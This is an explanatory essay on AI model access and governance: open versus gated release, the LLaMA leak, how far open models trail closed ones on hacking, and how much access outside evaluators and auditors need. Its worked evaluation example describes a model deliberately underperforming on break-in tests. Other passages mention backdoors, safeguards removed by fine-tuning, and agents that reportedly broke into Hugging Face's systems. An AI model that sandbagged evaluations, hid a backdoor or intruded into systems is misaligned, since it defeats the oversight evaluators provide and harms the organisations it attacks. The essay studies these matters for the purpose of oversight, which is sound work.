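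Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not distribute power in the way people assume. Using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argues that someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Nobody can enforce common rules for a model that everyone has already copied, so what people sometimes call democratising AI lacks the shared rule-making that democracy means in politics. Wide availability may not favour the weak either. If handcuffs were on sale everywhere, the police would still be the ones with legal permission to make arrests, and an employee who can get AI surveillance software still cannot start using it on the boss.

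The distinction is sound, but it only shows that open release doesn't create collective control, and structured access doesn't either. By default the developer keeps its power over everyone's use, and users lose a freedom they might otherwise have had. Shevlane accepts this, which is why he wants outside bodies involved. Governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and could require developers to give researchers a minimum level of access. An independent civil society body could set the standards instead. His answer to the objection therefore depends on institutions that did not yet exist for language models.

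The BigScience project released its model, BLOOM, openly to involve people whom large companies leave out and to let researchers study the model in depth. It divided the work among more than 30 working groups on subjects from the choice of data to the carbon footprint. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but it is hard to enforce because, as Solaiman notes, nobody can fully monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. Joelle Pineau of Meta gave another reason for openness at an event described on Princeton CITP's blog. She argued that developers hold themselves to a higher standard when they know that outsiders will examine their work.

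Some later defenders of open models asked critics for better evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, focus on marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. If a model only repeats instructions that are easy to find online, publishing it adds little danger. In early 2024 they found that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was a fair criticism of alarming claims about the models of the time, but the lack of evidence did not show that later models would be safe to publish. The marginal risk of an open model also depends on which others are already available, so the first to reach a dangerous level of capability adds the most risk.

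### The LLaMA leak

Meta had released OPT-175B as a gated download, sending the weights only to people it had approved. On 24 February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered researchers a family of language models on much the same terms, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Much of the appeal of the smaller models was that groups without much computing power could run them.

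Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted about a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan and that copies quickly spread across the internet. LLaMA performed as well as or better than much larger models, including GPT-3, and was now the most powerful language model that anyone could download. Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

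The leak should not have been a great surprise. Shevlane had warned that recipients pass information on, and in the same month as Meta's announcement Solaiman called gating an unreliable technical control for downloadable models. She cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. That case also shows that an interface protects a model only while the developer can keep the file secure. Solaiman still saw some use in gating as an obstacle, though one approved person can defeat it by leaking the weights.

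In June 2023 U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the leak of LLaMA regrettable but predictable. They asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or a sandbox on its own computers, which is more or less Shevlane's proposal. They also complained that LLaMA would write a letter pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, whereas ChatGPT refused. Better refusals would not have helped much after the leak, because anyone with the weights can remove them with further training.

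The senators had less to say about actual harm. Their examples for LLaMA included people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot called Alpaca that its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. They acknowledged that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen. The leak was therefore better evidence about whether a gated download stays gated than about whether open weights are dangerous. Unlike the senators, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that openness does more good than restricted release. It noted that Stanford was holding back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta, and that people with worse intentions would not ask.

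Meta soon made the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, widely available. It later also offered access through an API, for its April 2026 model Muse Spark.

### What control is worth when open models follow

By late 2026 developers were restricting particular abilities as well as whole models. OpenAI gives different users different degrees of access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In 2022 Shevlane had suggested tiered access for different kinds of user, which only works if the developer keeps the weights private.

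Other developers soon publish models nearly as good as the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months.

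An average over many abilities may be a poor guide to the ones that developers restrict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking in particular. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks. On one of them, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

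Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, and they asked again. A full run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with this model, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6, but rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. These estimates come from different tests, so they can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says that CAISI and Epoch AI use simple standard set-ups, without the specialised coding tools that developers train their models to use. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so results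 may not carry over to a well-guarded company. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

Even so, when a developer restricts a capability, something similar will probably be freely available within a year. If the ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping a novice make a weapon, restriction only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on what people do in that time. Computer security is somewhat different because attackers and defenders compete. If defenders always have models several months ahead of those available to most attackers, they keep an advantage even though attackers eventually get access to models as good as each one. AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time.

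A head start in finding flaws may be of limited use to defenders if repairs reach users slowly. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before their users receive the update. In an October 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. But defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this argument for openness overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

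Closed developers have some influence over how long the lag lasts. If rivals catch up partly by training on a closed model's answers, the developer could slow them down by limiting queries and detecting copying better. These measures would not slow rivals who catch up through their own research.

Developers of open models can also delay release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking skills, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. This was a staged release like GPT-2's, but on a much shorter schedule. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

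## How much access an outside evaluator needs

Shevlane wanted developers to offer researchers more than a model's answers, but left open how much more each kind of research would need. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked for the minimum access that lets outsiders do useful safety research, so that developers could grant it without giving away more than necessary.

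### Five kinds of access

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it calculates a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Each logit is divided by the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the result. A sampling algorithm then picks a token. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2.

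The first of Bucknall and Trager's five kinds of access is sampling. In the simplest case, a researcher's software sends prompts and collects the answers. A more permissive API also returns the logits or probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, and lets the researcher change the sampling algorithm.

The second kind of access is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts with the desired answers. A researcher who can also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, can penalise or reward particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes it more likely to produce those that score well.

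Inspecting means looking inside the model. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model uses them to calculate different intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input. Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower a chosen measure of error. A researcher can also train a probe, a small program meant to detect something from the activations, such as whether the model is lying.

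Modifying means changing the model's internal values while it runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets one component to zero and sees which answers change. The last category is background information: the model's size, its training data and method, copies saved during training, and families of models that differ in a single respect, such as size.

These categories can't be ranked simply from least to most access. A researcher can ablate a component without seeing its original values, and someone who has all the weights may know very little about the training data.

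### What researchers used and what they lacked

Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. They took 30 from five AI organisations and found the other 36 among papers that cited those. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and relied on their own organisation's models in 26 of them. Academics wrote 18 and relied on their own organisation's models in only one. They used open models in ten, an API in five and a mixture in two.

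| Research area | Papers | Used only an API | Most important access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, model families, background information |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Sampling, preferably with fine-tuning; model families |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unusual inputs) | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

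Because the search started from companies' papers, it may overstate how much of the field works inside companies. It also misses projects that people abandoned for lack of access, since those produced no papers.

The pair also interviewed 12 researchers, which fills part of that gap. Seven, all academics, said access affected which projects they took on. One said a project on how models respond to fine-tuning would be impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them. Another wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says x stands for a certain word and then keeps using x. GPT-4 did this easily, but the big open models struggled, so there was little point in searching them for the mechanism behind the ability.

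Eight interviewees complained about missing information. The paper gives the example of a researcher who published a study explaining a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on people's ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer hadn't, which made the explanation useless, although the behaviour was real.

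Evaluators had the fewest problems with access, since most of their tests needed only prompts and answers, though the API fees for enough runs could strain a university budget. Interpretability researchers wanted the most access, and one said that "you'd need everything". But because their methods were still immature, they mostly studied tiny models, and lack of access to the largest ones was not yet holding them back. The interviewees agreed that mature methods would be very valuable for safety tests but disagreed about whether they would arrive. One compared the task to neuroscience, which the interviewee thought had barely advanced in 30 years towards explaining how the brain works.

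### The research API

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a research API with five features beyond ordinary sampling. They also recorded what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on 10 August 2023, which shows how far each feature was from existing practice.

- Model information. Researchers should know exactly which model they are using, roughly how large it is, how the developer fine-tuned it and what data it learned from. None of the three APIs provided this, although OpenAI had recently published a list matching the models in its papers to those in its API, which one interviewee found hugely helpful.
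- Logits and control over sampling. These allow standard measures of performance and show the range of a model's behaviour. OpenAI revealed the probabilities of up to five likely next tokens, and the other two revealed none. All three allowed some control over sampling.
- Stable versions. Old models should stay available after new ones appear, so that other researchers can repeat an experiment.
- Fine-tuning. Researchers should at least have the supervised kind, with a description of the procedure. OpenAI offered it only for its base GPT-3 models. Anthropic and Google did not offer it as standard.
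- Model families. These let researchers change one thing at a time. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes and Anthropic sold a large and a small model, while Google had no comparable family.

They left out inspecting and modifying, which they considered too sensitive for such early methods. They also wanted to reserve the more revealing features for researchers who had earned the developer's trust. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a researcher. A scientist who learns a model's size in confidence may also be unable to publish a result that depends on it.

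Developers have since extended some of this access. By early 2026 customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, and some invited evaluators could read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that developers often still limit external evaluators to black-box access and give them little information about the model. Outsiders can work on the internals of open-weight models, which are far better than those of 2023 but still some months behind the best closed ones.

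### Testing one safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a company's network on its own. An evaluator with ordinary API access gives the model 500 break-in exercises on simulated networks. The model refuses 400 of them and fails the other 100.

The 500 failures are harder to interpret than a single success, which would have disproved the claim. If the 100 real attempts are typical, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 3%. A rate just under 3% might still be too high if an attacker can try a thousand times. The evaluator also knows almost nothing about what the model would have done in the 400 cases it refused, and somebody may find a prompt that gets round those refusals. Access to the model's probabilities would help a little, because the evaluator could see whether the model gave the right command a 30% chance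 or practically none at the step where an attempt went wrong.

The evaluator then gets permission to fine-tune the model and trains it on 200 worked solutions to harmless practice exercises. The model stops refusing and completes 90 of the 500 break-ins. The developer's claim was wrong, because the model could already do this before the fine-tuning but refused to. The developer might object that the fine-tuning taught the model to hack. That is unlikely with so few examples, but the evaluator can't rule it out without knowing what the model had learned before.

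With access to the training data, the evaluator finds that it contains published solutions to 60 of the 90 exercises. The evaluator then writes new exercises, and the model's success rate falls by more than half. The model can still break into networks, though less often than the earlier score suggested.

Finally, the evaluator trains a probe on the activations to detect when the model gives a wrong answer even though it has worked out the right one. The probe flags 40 of the original 100 failures. When the evaluator suppresses the activations that triggered the probe, the model completes 15 of those 40 exercises. This would be good evidence that the model had been underperforming in tests, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. If the probe had found nothing, the evaluator could draw only a weak conclusion, because a probe can miss cases its training did not cover.

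### The case against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators cannot audit a model rigorously if they see only its inputs and outputs. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the choice is limited by what the evaluator thinks of. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and a tester who does not know it is unlikely to type it by chance. Casper and colleagues also warned that evaluators with only this access may misjudge what caused an answer, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

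White-box access gives an evaluator more methods to choose from. The evaluator can use gradients to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, or alter the activations to see what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as how the developer trained it. They thought auditors could work through a special API or at the developer's offices, so developers would not have to hand over the weights.

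Some later experiments support the case for white-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team limited to an API did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than those that read its answers. White-box access therefore helps in some cases, but how much depends on what the auditor is looking for.

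Bucknall and Trager's finding that sampling was enough for many evaluations is consistent with this. They asked whether outsiders could do useful work, and a test that uncovers one dangerous ability is useful. Casper and colleagues asked when an audit justifies confidence that a model is safe, which is a much higher standard. A developer can't fairly cite Bucknall and Trager's finding as a reason to give auditors only API access.

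### What deeper access costs the developer

Developers worry about losing their intellectual property. In 2024 researchers showed that a commercial API's outputs could reveal part of the model behind it. Deeper access reveals more, and Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could approximately reconstruct its weights. Even knowing a model's size can help competitors by giving them a target. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

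To measure the worst a model can do, outside evaluators may want a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A dishonest evaluator could use that version for a real attack, as could a thief who stole an evaluator's password. The developer also has to pay for computing time, security and staff to supervise the evaluators, and sharing the training data may raise legal problems.

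The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to map these risks with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI developers, and held three workshops in late 2025. Their access and risk matrix pairs types of access, from ordinary queries to control over the computers that run the model, with dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rate most combinations low, medium or high and mark the rest as not applicable.

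Ordinary queries are rated high-risk for getting round safeguards and medium-risk for theft, because a rival could train a copy of the model on the answers. Access to read the model's internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Access to change them is the most dangerous overall, because somebody could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator can keep such changes from reaching those users by working on a separate copy.

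Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a project ends make almost every other risk worse, so Hurel and colleagues recommend security keys, accounts that expire automatically and checks on who still has access. They also suggest secure environments from which nobody can export the model's weights, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. The closest is the LLaMA leak, the kind of accident that structured access is meant to prevent. The matrix also leaves out the benefits of each kind of access. A developer can use it to choose precautions, but it does not justify refusing access that a serious test requires.

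Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks with methods that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of everything a visitor opens. That seems right for documents and limited technical access, but less certain for the weights of a very capable model, where one failure could be irreversible.

### Keeping both the model and the test private

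Evaluators also need to keep some of their tests secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model on them, and a good score then means little. Some tests also contain information that should not circulate, such as how to grow a pathogen. In a 2025 position paper, Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued that effective outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs mutual privacy, meaning that each side can protect its secrets from the other.

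The non-profit OpenMined has proposed an approach in which the evaluator writes a testing program using a mock version of the model and data. The program then runs remotely on the real system, and the evaluator gets the results. On its own, this approach protects the developer better than the evaluator, because whoever runs the program may be able to read it.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner look inside, can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and only the agreed results come out. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation on a secret model gave a certain result without revealing the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to take the score on trust.

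Charnock and colleagues consider both methods promising but not ready for reliable use at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and the methods need to become more efficient to handle computations as large as a frontier model's. The methods would also suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, in which the evaluator decides what to try next after seeing an odd result.

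### Access levels and the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their legal duties, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it does not specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap.

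At AL1, which they match to best practice, the evaluator has black-box access and minimal information, such as a list of the safeguards and of topics left out of the training data. They think this might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, which they consider the state of the art, adds grey-box access, meaning limited access to the internals. The evaluator can see log-probabilities and some activations, fine-tune the model on chosen data, and learn how the developer ran its own tests. They suggest AL2 for a model significantly more capable than its predecessors.

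AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune with a custom loss function and study the developer's full test reports. It might suit a model with a large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include the weights themselves in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues note that an API can support some white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

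The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and it is slightly awkward because it makes the least access on offer "best practice". The paper, which Casper co-wrote, claims only that AL1 gives basic assurance, but a company that wanted to do as little as possible could still quote the "best practice" label.

Evaluators also need enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or find out why an old one failed, so white-box access may go largely unused. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

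Outside evaluators also depend on insiders for facts they cannot check. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no statement, but METR could not verify it.

The gap between outside and internal investigators' access was still wide in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigators were three METR researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigators presumably had none of these limits.

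### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get more access might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how far these can replace one another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Across 1,650 simple models, using a larger auditor reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the larger auditors more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense because the gap depends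 only on the model's outputs, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

In the second task, a cheating developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the switch. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on how well they separated honest cases from dishonest ones, where 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. Auditors who saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries they made. Access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, access to the layer of activations nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05.

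The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the auditors scored 0.90 on average. When they also had activations from the layer nearest the output, they scored 0.98, or 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less on average. If this held more widely, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit of white-box access by exposing a single layer.

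This finding may not hold very widely. The auditors had learned from cases in which the researchers told a model to lie about simple facts. On other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Some auditors did no better than chance. Extra training data often lowered scores, perhaps because the auditors had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. A real auditor would rarely know in advance which kind to expect.

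The models in the first two tasks were also very small, with five input features, and far simpler than a commercial chatbot. Goyal and colleagues do not claim that their exact trade-offs apply elsewhere. They recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together, according to what the audit is meant to establish. Even then, a level of access that is adequate for one developer's model could be too little for another's. Auditors who read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

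## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Access, data and computing power are of little use if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds, and an auditor that wants the company's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in other industries, including company accounts, organic food, nursing homes and toys, and gathered the evidence on what makes them work. They concluded that a third-party audit may hardly differ from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and need not do much about the result.

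### Five features of an audit system

Raji and colleagues compare the schemes on five features: how an audit's target and scope are set, how independent the auditor is, what privileges the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what must happen after the audit.

Some schemes audit everybody, but where auditors are scarce, regulators can use complaints to choose whom to audit. The US Food and Drug Administration does this when it re-examines drugs and devices that repeatedly appear in reports of bad reactions. One study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But some people complain less than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report bad streets to a city hotline. An AI regulator that relied on complaints would have to correct for this.

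The auditor also needs a precise question. US guidance on reporting climate risks was so loose that some companies disclosed nothing, some used stock phrases and others gave detailed figures. Raji and colleagues would therefore ask an auditor whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased.

The evidence on independence is the strongest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing the client contributed. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The evidence is mixed on whether making auditors rotate between clients helps, because a new auditor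 may catch old mistakes but needs time to learn how the company works.

Auditors' main privilege is access to confidential information, and every scheme in the comparison provides some. This access is less useful when the company controls it. Audits by the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They also propose protecting auditors from retaliation, since companies have threatened uninvited auditors with legal action.

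Without training and common standards, even honest auditors disagree. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions differed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes.

Publishing audit results should put pressure on companies to improve, but the evidence is mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspectors had to publish their findings, while others found no effect. In ten places that graded restaurants, the grades were inflated and inconsistent, and grading took inspectors away from more serious hazards.

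Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the features may depend on one another. For example, access may matter only if the auditor is independent.

### The Gujarat experiment

Much of the best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private firm visits in three seasons of the year and measures what the plant puts into the air and water.

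The old system already had several of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. The regulator certified the audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

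The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- For a random 20% of the readings, staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same place.
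- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants that had stayed under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

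Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but in the re-checks only 41% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

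The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this, and the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

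The trial doesn't quite support the claim for which Raji and colleagues cite it, that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool of government money. The money came from funds raised for the study, and the source of payment changed together with the other three parts, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that the parts would work well separately. A plant could easily bribe an auditor that nobody re-checks, and an auditor that still depended on plants for work would want a reputation for leniency.

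The re-checks may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and they can rerun an automated test on a language model if the developer keeps that version available, but they have no instrument for measuring whether a company's managers take warnings seriously. Random assignment also needs a reasonable supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, which would probably suit AI companies.

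### A board, an incident database and a registry

Raji and colleagues propose three institutions for AI. The first is an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of public companies. The AI board would set standards for auditors, vet those who want access and discipline those who break the rules. It could also require rotation and forbid auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay. The accounting board's record gives the proposal some support, since its inspections improved the quality of audits, partly because weaker audit firms left the market.

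The second is a national database where anyone could report harm from an algorithm. Regulators would use it to pick targets, and could pay outside auditors, through contracts or bounties, to investigate systems that receive repeated complaints. Companies and public agencies would first have to disclose which systems they use, because a rejected rental applicant, for example, cannot report a screening program she doesn't know about.

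The third is a registry of audit results. Every audit would produce a report, with a summary available to the public or to people whose requests were approved. This would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result and easier for later auditors to check whether it had kept its promises. Repeated audits showed, for example, that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

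The registry need not reveal trade secrets. The Food and Drug Administration publishes only a summary and limited data when it decides on a medical device. The accounting board does not publish the defects it finds in an audit firm if the firm corrects them within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

Raji and colleagues want professional bodies to accredit auditors and are sceptical of government licences. Several studies found that stricter licensing made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants, and another found no meaningful difference for dentists' patients. The results for teachers were mixed. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people who can do a job, and demand for AI auditors is likely to grow. Governments lack the staff to inspect everything themselves, and accreditation still leaves room for public oversight. Other writers proposed instead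 that governments license private regulators.

The case against licensing seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that accreditation would work much better. Gujarat's auditors had official certificates and still falsified readings. A credential helps only if somebody is prepared to revoke it, as the Food and Drug Administration can when an accredited food auditor approves a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. Under Raji and colleagues' proposal, AI auditors could lose their accreditation for selling a company's information to competitors or failing to keep data secure. The proposal would also open accreditation to journalists, law firms and campaign groups, because academics tend to study what is new enough to publish.

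### Should the auditor and the company work together?

Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors and developers to collaborate. Raji and colleagues had already criticised two audits of hiring software in which the audited company took part.

Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job candidates, hired academics to audit it. They examined the code and tested the system on deliberately biased data, and called this a "cooperative audit". Pymetrics helped frame the questions and paid for the work. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper, and a contract limited what the auditors could share. When Pymetrics advertised the result as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter.

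HireVue, which sold automated job interviews and assessments, hired a consultancy called ORCAA to audit one of its assessments. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside the company and read the assessment's documentation, but did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

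These audits had different faults. The Pymetrics auditors saw code that an uninvited researcher could not have obtained, and they presented their full method and results at an academic conference. Their main concession was over which questions the audit would ask, and a company can cooperate fully with an audit that avoids its weak points. HireVue gave its auditor less access and controlled more of what happened after the audit. The two cases are therefore better evidence against letting a company control its audit than against cooperation between companies and auditors.

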